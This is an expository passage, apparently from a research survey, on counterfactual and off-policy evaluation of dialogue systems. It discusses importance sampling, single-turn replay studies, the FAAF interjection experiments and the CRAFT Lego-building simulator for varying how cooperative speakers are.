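Zhang and colleagues dealt with the two sources of bias separately. They compared only counsellors on the same shift, where the service assigns clients more or less at random, because some counsellors might get easier clients depending on when they work. They measured each counsellor's habits in the even-numbered conversations and the outcomes in the odd-numbered ones, because clients also influence how counsellors write. A cheerful client can make the counsellor sound cheerful in that conversation, but has no effect on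 how a different client rates the next.

Several apparent effects shrank or vanished. Counsellors with longer conversations had seemed much better at bringing them to a proper close, but most of this association disappeared once Zhang and colleagues measured length and closure in different conversations. The original association was nearly circular, since a client who leaves early makes the conversation short and prevents a proper close. Positive language also mostly reflected the circumstances. Writing longer messages and echoing the client's words were both still associated with better ratings.

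This is good evidence about which counsellors to give more conversations to, but weaker evidence about what to teach them. Zhang and colleagues note that wordiness might just be a sign of something else, such as eloquence, in which case telling counsellors to write more could be useless. Assignment within shifts also wasn't perfectly random, because the service prioritises clear cases of suicidal thinking.

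The Lego recordings don't allow the same approach because each group had only one conversation, so there is no second one in which to measure the outcome. A researcher could collect suitable data by having each Director work with a series of different Builders, assigned at random. This would show whether groups do better with Directors who tend to be clear, but not whether making a particular Director clearer would help.

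### Behaviour that the recordings hardly contain

Importance sampling also requires the probability that the recorded speaker would say what they said, which is unknown when the speaker is a person. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Training for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a model on human replies and used it in place of the unknown human policy. They then worked out which random draws would have led this model to give the person's actual reply, and fed the same draws to a different policy to get a counterfactual reply. This comes closer to the question about Group 3 than an average does, because it starts from one particular reply. But it yields only that speaker's alternative words, not the partner's answer to them, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues used it to train chatbots, not to evaluate them. It also assumes a particular way that chance affects people's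 choice of words, which recordings can't confirm.

The remaining condition is overlap, which means that the recordings must contain the behaviour asked about in every situation where it matters. Directors who want to finish the structure have no reason to give false instructions on purpose, so the recordings contain mostly accidental falsehoods, probably from moments when people were already confused. The recordings are therefore poor evidence about the maxim of Quality.

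Recordings can also cover too little because the recorded speakers do their job well. Jiang and colleagues wanted to evaluate chatbots that sell airline tickets, and they had over 400,000 conversations between human sellers and customers. They decided not to base their estimates on these conversations because human sellers almost always book the right ticket, while the chatbots failed in many ways that the recordings didn't cover.

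Without overlap, different methods can give contradictory answers. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) reports a case from tutoring software, where a policy decides which exercise a student gets next. The recorded policy scored 0.641. For one proposed replacement, importance sampling gave 0.537 and a fitted model of student performance gave 0.787, so the first method implied that the change would do harm and the second that it would help a lot. The estimates probably differed because the fitted model predicted that harder exercises would bring benefits that the logs didn't support.

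Overlap, taken literally, can never hold in a long conversation because almost every history is unique. Analysts therefore describe behaviour more coarsely. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, reduced their health coach's actions to which tool to use, if any, and whether to give a concise or a detailed reply. That leaves eight possible actions, and a simple model can estimate how likely each one was.

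Ozolcer and Bae's data came from seven students and 280 rated turns. A policy of always using a tool had the highest total score, 0.304 against 0.044 for never using one, but the 95% intervals overlapped. They also report that constant tool use harmed users who knew little about health but were confident in themselves. With seven people divided into four types, one or two individuals could easily account for this. Because they treat each turn as a separate decision, their method doesn't show how whole conversations would have gone, and they sensibly make no claim about a policy's long-run value.

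Coarse categories also change what the analyst is estimating. If the analyst labels each of a Director's turns as cooperative or uncooperative, reweighting the recordings estimates what would happen if Directors produced the same kinds of cooperative turns as before, only more often. The estimate doesn't cover a language model that is cooperative in a new way, for example by drawing up a numbered plan for the whole structure.

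### What twenty turns do to 500 conversations

Even with this two-way labelling, known probabilities and no hidden causes, long conversations cause trouble because the weights multiply. Suppose again that the recorded Directors are cooperative in 60% of turns and the target is 95%. The mean squared weight for one turn is

$$0.6\left(\frac{0.95}{0.6}\right)^2+0.4\left(\frac{0.05}{0.4}\right)^2\approx 1.51.$$

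If turns are independent, this becomes $1.51^{10}$, or about 62, after ten turns, and about 3,800 after twenty. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, give the usual formula for how much information is left, the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Since the weights average 1, the effective sample size is roughly the number of conversations divided by the mean of the squared weights. This gives about 8 for 500 conversations of ten turns and about 0.13 for 500 conversations of twenty turns.

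A value below 1 means that the recordings probably contain no conversations like the ones we want to evaluate. Under the target policy, 74% of twenty-turn conversations would have at most one uncooperative turn, but we would expect only 0.26 such conversations among 500 recordings. A typical recording has twelve cooperative turns and gets a weight of about 0.000015, whereas a fully cooperative one would get a weight of 9,800 and determine the result by itself. The formula can't give a value below 1 when applied to actual data, so an analyst who relies on it may not notice that the relevant conversations are missing.

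Landesberg and Narayan prove a limit that shows the problem more directly. Take any set of conversations that makes up a share $\alpha$ of those under the new policy and a share $\beta$ of those under the recorded one. Leaving out a factor that can only make it larger, the standard error of an importance-weighted estimate is at least

$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of recordings and $\sigma$ is how much the outcome varies by chance within the set. For conversations with at most one uncooperative turn, $\alpha$ is 0.74 and $\beta$ is about 0.0005. If success is a coin toss, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the standard error is at least 0.72. That is useless for a success rate, which has to lie between 0 and 1.

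This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, which gives every turn the same 60% chance of being cooperative, whatever came before. Suppose instead that half of the Directors are cooperative in 90% of turns and the other half in 30%, which also averages 60%. After twenty turns, the mean squared weight is only 1.7 for the first half, so their 250 conversations give an effective sample size of about 145. For the second half, the mean squared weight is nearly four billion. We could learn quite a lot about groups whose Directors are already cooperative, but almost nothing about the groups that most need help.

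The Lego task also has three Directors, which makes the problem worse than in the example. If all three speak in each of twenty turns and all three change their policy, each weight is a product of sixty ratios, and the mean squared weight is over 50 billion.

Landesberg and Narayan found that importance sampling can fail even without a long conversation. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and tried to rank five versions of a chatbot by the quality of single replies. The original weights left almost none of the effective sample size, less than 1% in the worst cases. Smoothing the weights raised it to over 80%, but the method still ranked only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Smoothing evens out the weights but doesn't add the kinds of replies that the log lacks. The calculated probabilities were also unreliable. Comparing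 a model with a copy of itself should have made every weight 1, but the effective sample size was only 26% of the maximum.

Having each version write new replies and scoring those worked, ranking 94% of pairs correctly. This is easy for single replies, because the model can write another one, but in a conversation somebody then has to answer the new reply.

### How the methods did on real dialogue systems

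The best results from recordings alone come from ENIGMA, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021. They had 20 people talk five times to each of 24 ticket-selling chatbots and score every conversation. They then estimated each chatbot's average score using only the conversations with the other 23.

ENIGMA directly estimates one ratio, $\zeta(s,a)$, which is how often reply $a$ in situation $s$ would occur under the new policy compared with how often it occurs in the recordings. It therefore doesn't multiply ratios turn by turn or need the probabilities with which the recorded chatbots chose their words. In many problems this helps with long horizons, because different paths can lead to the same situation. In ENIGMA, however, the situation is the entire conversation so far, which can arise in only one way, so the exact ratio still compares the probabilities of entire conversations. If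 ENIGMA avoids the explosion, it must do so by approximation. It uses RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, which can treat similar conversations alike even when the words differ.

ENIGMA's estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the scores that people gave, compared with 0.73 for self-play with a fitted customer. The gap was wider among the better chatbots, at 0.89 against 0.37. On a set of 29 chatbots built for casual conversation, ENIGMA's correlation was 0.97, but it fell to 0.65 when Jiang and colleagues left out the data from chatbots similar to the one being tested. So the method does well when people have already talked to something very like the new system, which isn't true of a Director much more cooperative than any on record.

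In *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) tried the value-function approach on recorded conversations between two people. They used MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 conversations in which one person plays an assistant and helps another find hotels, restaurants and so on. For each of several dialogue systems, they trained a critic, a program that estimates $Q$. The critic takes the real conversation up to some point and the system's own next action, and estimates the chance of eventual success. It makes several predictions and keeps the lowest to guard against overconfidence where data is scarce.

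Paid users then held 400 conversations with each of four systems. The critic's estimates had a correlation of 0.755 with the success rates that users reported, much better than the −0.46 of the standard measure, which pastes a system's replies into recorded conversations. But with only four systems, a correlation as strong as 0.755 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The critic also gave all four systems nearly the same value, from 49 to 52 out of 100, although their success rates with users ranged from 55% to 91%, so at best it could rank the systems but not measure how much better one was than another.

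A conventional user simulator, partly built from hand-written rules, did better than the critic in the same study. Its success rates correlated at 0.991 with those of the paid users. Overlap may explain why this looks like the opposite of what was found by Jiang and colleagues. They had recordings of people talking to very similar chatbots, while Lubis and colleagues had recordings of people talking to people.

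*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) fits a $Q$-function to logged conversations and uses it to score a language model's possible replies without simulating the rest of the conversation. It uses these scores to train the model, then collects new logs from the model after each round of training. This is a sensible way to get overlap, because the recordings stay close to the current policy, but it requires repeatedly deploying new policies to people.

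In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead trained a simulator on the logs. They tested it on language models that answer research questions, shop online and carry out tasks in text-based games. The importance weights between the recorded and new policies spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Plain importance sampling tended to rank the policies backwards, with an average rank correlation of −0.61 with their true performance. The doubly robust estimator averaged −0.15, and the best of the older methods averaged 0.48, partly because of rounding errors that happened to help. The learned simulator averaged 0.82 and was the only method with a positive correlation in all six comparisons.

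Most of those comparisons involved only five policies, all the same model with increasing amounts of random action mixed in. These are probably easier to tell apart than a fairly cooperative Director and a very cooperative one. The simulator also had to predict web pages and game descriptions, not people. Still, the result suggests that when overlap is poor, predicting the next response works better than reweighting the recorded data. However, the ten annotated Lego groups are far too few to train a realistic Builder from scratch.

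## Replacing single turns in recorded conversations

Reweighting has problems mainly because it tries to evaluate whole conversations. A more modest approach is to keep the real conversation history $h$ up to some point, replace the next utterance $a$, and evaluate only the new utterance or the reply to it. This doesn't require multiplying weights or predicting what a person would do over many later turns.

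Researchers replace single turns in two ways. In fixed-context evaluation, a model writes the next utterance after a recorded history, and the researcher scores it without continuing the conversation. In utterance replay, the researcher rewrites something a person said and gets a new reply from the listener. Replay requires a listener who can return to exactly the same situation. It therefore works with a chatbot, which can read the same transcript any number of times, but not with the Builder in Group 3, who has already heard "The long".

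### Letting a model take the next turn

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) used fixed contexts to test whether language models check that they have understood people. They counted three kinds of utterance: questions that clarify something already said ("Did you mean...?"), follow-up questions that ask for more, and bare acknowledgements such as "I see". They took 100 one-on-one conversations from each of three collections, which cover emotional support, English lessons and requests to donate to charity.

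Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was about to speak, Shaikh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 all the earlier messages and a brief instruction such as "Roleplay a therapist". They saved the model's message for scoring, put the human's original message back, and moved on to the next turn. Each of these human messages therefore has a model-written counterpart based on the same history. After GPT-4 did well on a sample that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, it sorted both sets of messages.

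On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain any of the three acts. In the emotional support conversations, 28% of the human messages contained a follow-up question, compared with 11% of the model's. The model never asked a clarifying question there, while the humans did in 3% of their messages. The model also tended to ask questions at different moments than the humans did. When Shaikh and colleagues added a prompt meant to fix the problem, follow-up questions rose to 42%, above the human rate, but clarifying questions reached only about 1%. The models date from 2023, so we can infer little about current ones from these results.

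The comparison is fair in that the model and the human supporter face the same person at the same moment, so neither gets easier clients. But putting the human's message back after each turn hides how the model's own replies would shape the conversation. By the tenth turn, the human supporter has asked several questions, and the model can read the answers. In a conversation of its own, it would have less information. It might ask more questions or keep giving advice based on guesses, and a fixed context can't show which it would do.

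### Rewriting what a person said

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi et al., 2026) goes further by examining the listener's reply. It reports studies of two games, Connect Four and Othello. In the Othello study, 111 people solved an endgame puzzle with help from a chat assistant, GPT-5.5, and then two similar puzzles alone. The assistant knew the best move and could give it on request.

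Players who thought aloud in more of their messages did better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and players who more often asked for the solution did worse (−0.22). Players also did better later if the assistant had more often described the state of the board (0.23), and worse if it had more often named the best move (−0.24).

As with the crisis counsellors, these associations could have other explanations. Someone who pays close attention to the board may both think aloud and play well. Li and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on one link in the causal chain, whether the wording of a message changes the assistant's reply. They had another language model edit real messages as lightly as possible. "Would a7 be a good move now?" became "What would be a good move now?", which asks for a solution instead of an opinion on the player's own idea. "What would you recommend now?" became "How did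 b7 turn out?", which looks back instead of forward. The assistant then replied to both versions, given the same conversation history, board and instructions.

In 32 pairs, changing a forward-looking question to a backward-looking one raised the share of replies that described the board from 16% to 94%. In 149 pairs, changing a request for an opinion to a request for a solution raised the share that named the best move from 46% to 94%. The opposite edit, in 132 pairs, lowered that share from 94% to 74%. The effects were nearly as large in the full set of pairs. The first edit added a description of the board in 86 of 131 pairs and removed one in a single pair, a net gain of 65 percentage points. The net change was +42 points for the second edit and −22 points for its opposite.

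This is strong evidence about the next reply because nobody had to simulate the listener. The assistant in the replays was the same model the players had used, so a player who sent the edited message could have received the same answer.

It is less clear what the edits changed. "How did b7 turn out?" is about a different move from "What would you recommend now?", and an assistant that responds by describing the position is answering the question. To turn "what should I do next?" into "should I play a7 next?", the editing model had to invent a proposal for the player. If a7 was the best move, "yes" presumably counted as naming it. That could be one reason these edited requests still got the best move 74% of the time, compared with only 46% for the players' own proposals. The conversation history may be another reason, since players who ask for solutions have often done so before and the assistant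 may continue in the same style.

A panel of language models labelled the replies. Its agreement with a human coder was good for naming the best move (0.81) but only moderate for describing the board (0.51), where the largest effect appeared.

Li and colleagues repeated the two edits that had raised these shares with three other assistants:

| Assistant | Replies describing the board, before and after the edit | Replies naming the best move, before and after the edit |
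|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% → 100% | 15% → 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% → 64% | 33% → 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% → 94% | 46% → 94% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 42% → 85% | 3% → 28% |

The effect had the same direction in all eight comparisons, but its size varied a lot. When asked directly for the solution, GPT-5.5 nearly always gave it, while Gemma did so only about a quarter of the time. So even for a single turn, the effect of a way of speaking depends on the assistant, and a test of only one assistant could easily have overstated or understated it.

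Li and colleagues limit their causal claim to the assistant's immediate response. The study does not show that asking backward-looking questions makes people better at Othello, because its evidence on performance is only correlational. The replays also did not test thinking aloud, which had the strongest association with later performance, because none of the edits added reasoning to a message or removed it.

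Li and colleagues first tried simulating the players. They gave language models a range of personas, tools for viewing the board and making moves, and 14 real messages to imitate. Some human patterns reappeared in the resulting 270 conversations, such as direct answers to requests for solutions. But thinking aloud more than doubled the odds of a direct answer in the simulated conversations, whereas it had cut them by more than half in the human ones. Li and colleagues attributed this to the simulated players naming specific squares more often and doing several things in one message, so they went back to real messages and changed one at a time.

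That seems like the right decision for a question about the next reply, but it means the replays didn't test thinking aloud. Since the simulation failed on that, the study has no experimental evidence on its most interesting finding.

### The rest of the recording belongs to another conversation

One of the Othello conversations shows what a single replay can miss. A player proposes g2 because it would capture the most pieces. The assistant warns that g2 is next to an empty corner. The player objects that White can't take that corner, and the assistant goes through the line square by square to show that White can. The player then admits they hadn't realised that diagonals count. This player later tied for the best score in the study on the puzzles attempted without help.

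Suppose the player had opened with "what's my best move?" instead. The assistant would probably have named one, and the mistake about diagonals might never have come up. Replaying only the first message would show that the player got a move instead of a warning, but not that they missed learning a basic rule, which was explained two exchanges later in the recording. Reusing the recorded explanation wouldn't help, because it answers an objection that nobody has made in the new conversation.

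The same thing happens when researchers compare two models. Let $s(h,a)$ be the score of utterance $a$ after history $h$. Fixed-context evaluation of a policy $\pi$ estimates

$$E_{h\sim d_{\text{rec}},\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h)}\big[s(h,a)\big],$$

where $d_{\text{rec}}$ is the distribution of histories in the recordings. A model that took part in the conversation would help to create its own histories, and its average score would be

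$$E_{h\sim d_{\pi},\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h)}\big[s(h,a)\big].$$

The distributions $d_{\text{rec}}$ and $d_{\pi}$ are the same at the first turn but can differ after that. Each model has its own $d_{\pi}$, so from the second turn on, a difference in two models' scores could come from the models themselves or from the situations their earlier replies led to. This is the branching problem. Evaluating both models on $d_{\text{rec}}$ removes it, because neither model created the recorded situations.

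### Testing interjections without letting anyone answer

Two studies from Krishnaswamy's laboratory, published in May and September 2025, show the drawbacks of replacing single turns in recorded conversations. They tested similar models on the same tasks, first in fixed contexts and then in conversations that continued.

In the May study, Nath and colleagues trained a model to interject in group discussions, using a method they call the Frictional Agent Alignment Framework (FAAF). The method starts from a "frictive state", in which group members hold contradictory beliefs about something that matters to the task. A useful interjection gets them to slow down and look at the evidence again, without giving them the answer.

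Nath and colleagues used recorded conversations from two tasks. DeliData contains text chats from 500 groups working on the Wason card task, a well-known logic puzzle. The group sees four cards, for example D, A, 4 and 7, and has to decide which ones to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could. In the Weights Task, three people use a balance scale to work out the weights of five coloured blocks, knowing only that the red one weighs 10 grams. This dataset covers only ten groups, so the researchers had GPT-4o write many more conversations for training.

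GPT-4o also proposed interjections and scored them, which gave pairs of a better one, $f_w$, and a worse one, $f_l$. For a dialogue $x$ and a description $\phi$ of the group's disagreement, define

$$\Delta R=\log\frac{\pi(f_w\mid\phi,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_w\mid\phi,x)}-\log\frac{\pi(f_l\mid\phi,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(f_l\mid\phi,x)}.$$

This measures how much more strongly the new model $\pi$ favours the better interjection than a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. The reference model, called SFT for supervised fine-tuning, had simply learned to imitate good interjections. $\Delta R'$ is the same quantity with $\phi$ left out. FAAF minimises the average of

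$$\big(1-\beta(\Delta R+\Delta R')\big)^2,$$

which pushes the sum of the two towards $1/\beta$. The idea is that the model should prefer good interjections both when it has a description of the disagreement and when it has only the dialogue. Nath and colleagues compared FAAF with three established ways of training on preferences: IPO, which uses a similar squared loss with a single margin, DPO, and PPO.

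At each of 500 points in held-out DeliData conversations, GPT-4o chose between each model's interjection and the SFT model's. It preferred IPO's interjection in 70.1% of comparisons and FAAF's in 75.7%.

GPT-4o also rated each interjection on qualities such as relevance, specificity and "impact", which the instructions define as its potential to change the course of the group's reasoning. The impact rating is therefore a language model's guess at the answer to the counterfactual question. Nath and colleagues also point out that the highest scores implicitly go to models that stay close to what the participants went on to do. This is an odd standard, because an interjection is meant to change what they do.

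A small human check gives some support to the overall verdicts and less to the separate ratings. Two students agreed closely on which of two interjections was better on DeliData (0.92) and moderately on the Weights Task (0.58), but they hardly agreed on the qualities that made it better. Nath and colleagues suggest that qualities such as specificity may be the wrong ones to reward, because extra detail can break Grice's maxim of Quantity. A judge that rewards detail could then prefer less cooperative interjections.

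### Letting the conversations continue

*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, the September study, aimed partly to re-examine the earlier study's claims. In May, the researchers had given the divergence of conversations as a reason not to continue them, but in September they used it to justify roleplay.

The evaluation consisted of 50 ten-turn conversations for each task and model. In every turn, the trained model interjected, and then separate copies of GPT-4o-mini, each with its own personality, replied as the group members. The DeliData conversations started with the opening of a real human chat, so the history was real at first and became more artificial with every turn. The Weights Task conversations started with only the instructions.

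For DeliData, the main measure was whether the final choice of cards was exactly right. A second measure gave a quarter of a point for each of the four types of card that the group handled correctly. Here are both, next to the earlier results:

| Model | Wins against SFT in fixed contexts | Exact solutions in continued conversations | Partial score in continued conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 0.355 | 0.806 |
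| PPO | 68.9% | 0.409 | 0.767 |
| IPO | 70.1% | 0.352 | 0.825 |
| DPO | 70.8% | 0.418 | 0.831 |
| FAAF | 75.7% | 0.485 | 0.851 |

FAAF came first in every column. GPT-4o had preferred IPO's interjections to those of SFT 70% of the time, but IPO did no better than SFT at getting groups to the exact solution. So a clear preference for a model's individual interjections doesn't guarantee that groups will do better with that model.

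The partial scores agree more closely with the fixed-context test, ranking PPO, IPO, DPO and FAAF in the same order. The exception is SFT, which scored higher than PPO despite losing to it in 69% of the fixed-context comparisons. Groups with PPO changed their minds more often than any others, in 32% of cases from one turn to the next, but their accuracy improved the least over the conversation. An interjection can strongly influence people and still lead them to the wrong cards, and a judge who sees only the interjection has no good way to tell whether it will.

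On the Weights Task, FAAF beat SFT in 91.5% of fixed-context comparisons on simulated dialogues, and DPO beat SFT in 82.9%. When the conversations continued, groups with DPO ended up with slightly more shared beliefs than groups with FAAF, even after a deduction for errors (4.9 against 4.6). But 17% of what the DPO groups agreed on was wrong, compared with 7% for the FAAF groups, so which model did better depends on how much a false belief matters.

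There are several reasons to be careful with these comparisons. One test measures a language model's preference and the other measures whether a group solved a puzzle, so they could disagree even if branching made no difference. The researchers also retrained the models with new settings, and by the formulas in the two papers, FAAF's target margin rose from 0.1 to 5. In the second study, they made the models' choice of words less random. The partners were copies of a language model, which may respond to an interjection quite differently from people.

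The results are also less certain than the published standard errors imply. Those errors are around 0.01 for exact solutions, but they would be about 0.07 if each of the 50 conversations counted once. For the Weights Task, an appendix gives a formula that treats every turn as an independent trial, and something similar may explain the small errors here. With a standard error of 0.07, FAAF's lead of 0.13 over SFT is only about 1.3 standard errors of the difference, unless starting from the same openings made the comparison more precise. The tie between IPO and SFT is likewise compatible with IPO being ten points better or worse.

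I would therefore not conclude that fixed contexts rank models wrongly.

 The two studies show something narrower, which is that a high win rate leaves open whether anyone benefits.

### Partners who acknowledge advice and ignore it

*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* also offers a theory of why a good interjection might fail. The usual mathematical model of an agent is a Markov decision process, in which the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In a modified-action version, somebody else can alter the action before it takes effect. If $\pi^I$ is the policy of the model that interjects and $\pi^C$ describes what its partners make of an interjection, then the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$ is

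$$P_A(a\mid s)=\sum_{a'}\pi^I(a'\mid s)\,\pi^C(a\mid s,a').$$

Here $a'$ is what the model intended. Suppose the model suggests turning over an odd-numbered card but doesn't say that the even-numbered one is unnecessary. The group might follow the suggestion by adding the 7 to its existing choice of A and 4, and still have the wrong answer.

The paper proves that IPO and DPO train a model as if its suggestions always took effect unchanged, because their objectives don't include $\pi^C$. This is a reasonable warning about training on fixed data. But FAAF's loss doesn't include $\pi^C$ either, so the theorem doesn't explain why FAAF should cope better with partners who reinterpret what it says.

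To test this, the researchers ran the conversations again with an extra instruction telling the partners to pretend to accept each interjection but "in reality CONTINUE along your original reasoning path". FAAF again had the highest score for exact solutions, at 0.526. Four of the six models tested scored higher on this measure when their partners were supposed to ignore them, including IPO, which rose from 0.352 to 0.391. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the partial scores fell for all six models.

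The partners probably did not ignore the advice. The same prompt also told them to consider the suggestions and use them if relevant, and the extra instruction was absent from the final turn, when the group submitted its answer. If the partners had stuck to their original reasoning, they should have changed their minds less often. Instead, they changed their minds more often with four of the six models, and with FAAF the rate rose from 27% to 33%.

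The instruction had its largest effect on the Weights Task, where groups with FAAF went from 5.1 shared beliefs to 8.3. The researchers suggest that partners who kept rephrasing the same claims gradually settled on them. A simpler possible explanation is that partners told to sound as if they agree will probably express more agreement, and GPT-4o counted shared beliefs from what they said. Researchers don't have to decide how partners react when the context is fixed, but they do once the conversation continues. Here, a single instruction may have added about three beliefs to the count without making the group agree on anything more.

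## Building a simulator in which cooperativeness can be set

A simulator's prompts and code determine how everyone in a conversation reacts, and some parts of the prompts and code affect how much harm unclear or false speech can do. CRAFT, which Nath and colleagues built from the Lego task, is a useful example because they published its rules and prompts.

### The Lego task as a program

At the start of each game, a program generates a target. It stacks blocks three layers high at seven of the nine positions on the grid and picks a height of zero, one or two for each of the others. It fills each layer with a random mix of small and large blocks in five colours. Researchers can reuse a target under different conditions, which they couldn't do with the same group of people because the group would remember it.

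The program then gives each Director a text description of one wall. The second Director's wall shares one corner with the first's and another with the third's. If a large block lies along one wall and ends at a corner, the Director viewing the adjoining wall sees only its end, and the description lists it as a small block. In one published target, the second Director sees a large orange block in the bottom layer, while the first sees a small orange block in the same corner. If the first Director asks for a small orange block, the instruction matches what that Director sees and so satisfies the formal version of Quality, but it is wrong because the block is large. Even perfectly cooperative Directors will therefore sometimes mislead the Builder.

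On each turn, the Directors who speak receive their picture, the current board and the conversation so far, and each writes a private analysis and then a public message. In Nath and colleagues' games, one to three Directors speak per turn. Every Director also has one of five personalities, such as assertive or cautious, to make the messages less alike. These personalities are assigned in advance, so they stay the same when a researcher changes something else.

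The Builder reads the messages and can place a block, remove one or ask a question. A move checker rejects illegal moves. For example, only the top block of a stack can come off, and both ends of a large block must be at the same height. A failed move leaves the board unchanged but still uses a turn.

In their prompts, Nath and colleagues ask Directors for clear, concise and correct instructions, so a standard CRAFT Director is already trying to follow most of Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation. They tell the Builder to work out the layer from the board, never to trust the layer a Director names, and to follow the most specific instruction if all three Directors disagree.

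A Builder who followed these rules would not be misled by false statements about layers, and would prefer a detailed instruction to a vague one even if the detailed one was wrong. An experiment on false statements about layers would then partly measure the effect of the prompt. But the Builder doesn't always follow the rules. In one game, it spent three turns trying to remove an orange block from the bottom layer, as the Directors had asked, although the block was in the middle layer.

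### Two kinds of help for the Builder

Besides giving every team the same Builder, Nath and colleagues helped it find correct moves. On each turn, a program compares the board with the hidden target and finds every move that would make progress. Such a move can place the next block in a stack that is too short, or remove a block that is wrong, extra or in the way. The program tests these moves on a copy of the board and shows the Builder up to five of them. The Builder is supposed to choose the one a Director seems to be describing, or ask a question if none fits.

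This list reveals a lot about the target. Starting from an empty board, a Builder who ignored the Directors and always took the first move on the list would correctly fill at least 20 places in 20 turns. No target has more than 25 places, so completion would be at least 80%, while the best of the 15 teams reached 72%. The Directors matter in CRAFT mainly because the Builder is instructed to wait for them.

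The list also changes the effect of uncooperative speech. If a Director asks for a green block where the target has a yellow one, no listed move matches, so an obedient Builder asks a question. A person at the table would probably place the green block. If a Director forgets to mention a block's size, the Builder can read it off the list. An empty board can offer more than five correct moves, so a Director may give a perfect instruction for a move that isn't on the list.

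VanderHoeven and colleagues mostly used a different kind of help, the move exploration tool, which Nath and colleagues had built but left out of their own experiments. The Builder turns each Director's message into a move and tests it with the tool, which reports whether the move is legal and how much progress it makes. The Builder must then submit the move that makes the most progress, and must not ask a question just because the Directors disagree.

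The tool doesn't supply correct moves, so if all three Directors are wrong, the Builder may never find one. But if one Director asks for green and another for yellow, the tool shows which to follow. VanderHoeven and colleagues say it approximates what a pragmatic listener should do. That description seems generous, since a pragmatic listener infers what speakers mean from what they say, while the tool checks their instructions against the answer. The nearest equivalent at the table is for the Builder to hold a block over the board and ask "Right here?", but that takes time and a Director may give the wrong answer.

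VanderHoeven and colleagues ran games both with and without the tool. Without it, teams made so little progress that only a large benefit from more cooperative speech would be detectable.

### Ways of changing how a Director speaks

The simplest way to change a Director's cooperativeness is to specify it in the prompt. *ChatChecker* (2025) similarly simulates chatbot users by giving a model a persona in the prompt. Such an instruction takes one sentence and can target any maxim, but the researcher has little control over what else the model changes.

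In their own prompting experiments, VanderHoeven and colleagues varied the listener's instructions. They told a "literal" Builder to read each message at face value, and gave a "pragmatic" Builder questions to consider, such as which Director was most informative and whether anything seemed false or misleading. They didn't ask Directors to break any maxims, leaving deliberate violations to future work.

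Their results for individual maxims therefore come largely from comparing messages that happened to follow a maxim with messages that broke it. This comparison has the same confounding as the human recordings, since a cluttered board may cause both an inaccurate message and a failed move.

The rules of the game create some of the variation that VanderHoeven and colleagues study. For example, one Director's wall is sometimes complete from the start, which makes irrelevant instructions more likely. The researchers also generate three messages per turn and draw the speakers at random with replacement. One Director can therefore speak twice and leave the Builder with two instructions to choose between, which they count as a breach of Manner. If every Director is equally likely to be drawn each time, a Director speaks more than once in seven turns out of nine. Comparing those turns with the others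 would be close to a randomised experiment, but the researchers also take into account whose instruction the Builder followed, which isn't random.

**Altering the private information** is a cleaner way to study false speech. A researcher could change one yellow block to green in a Director's picture and leave the prompt unchanged. The Director would then describe the wrong colour in its usual tone and at its usual length. But a Director that is honestly mistaken may behave differently from a liar, for example by demanding that the Builder remove a correct yellow block. The researcher would also have to check the Director's messages against the original picture, because they would match the altered one. It is harder to create ignorance this way. In CRAFT, a blank square means that the place should be empty, so deleting a block from the picture gives the Director a false belief instead.

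**Rewriting the finished message** leaves the Director's reasoning unchanged. The Director writes a message, and a program or another model removes a detail before the Builder sees it. Li and colleagues edited real players' messages this way, but they needed only one reply. In a continuing game, the researcher has to decide which version goes into the conversation history. If the Director sees the edited version, it may notice that the detail is missing and supply it. If it sees the original, it will think the Builder has the detail.

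**Training** changes the policy itself. VanderHoeven and colleagues collected 6,201 pairs of messages from games between copies of GPT-4.1-mini. In each pair, the preferred message was the one the Builder had acted on. They trained open models to write messages more like the preferred ones.

Training with DPO changed how well the Directors followed several maxims at once. In a sample of games with Qwen3.5-9B as the Directors, the share of messages that named a block in the Director's picture rose from 72% to 94%. The share with the right size rose from 64% to 95%, and the share with the right layer from 34% to 75%. The longest message also shrank from 601 words to 390 in games with GPT-4.1-mini as the Builder, so the training changed accuracy and brevity together. VanderHoeven and colleagues point out that training on these games makes the Directors sound more like GPT-4.1-mini, which could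 help them when GPT-4.1-mini is the Builder.

**Swapping the model** changes even more. GPT-5.4-mini's messages to the same Builder were 13 to 41 words long, while the untrained Qwen model's were 65 to 601, and the two surely differ in how well they read their pictures. A swap is the right experiment for someone choosing between two models, but they would learn little about cooperativeness from it.

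### Labels that depend on how the conversation went

Researchers can also train a simulator on recorded human conversations with labelled speakers, then have it simulate a speaker with a chosen label. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi et al., 2026) shows that this gives wrong results if the label depends on the whole conversation. For example, a customer may be labelled "frustrated" because the recorded assistant was bad. When the simulator plays a frustrated customer with a much better assistant, the customer still gets angry.

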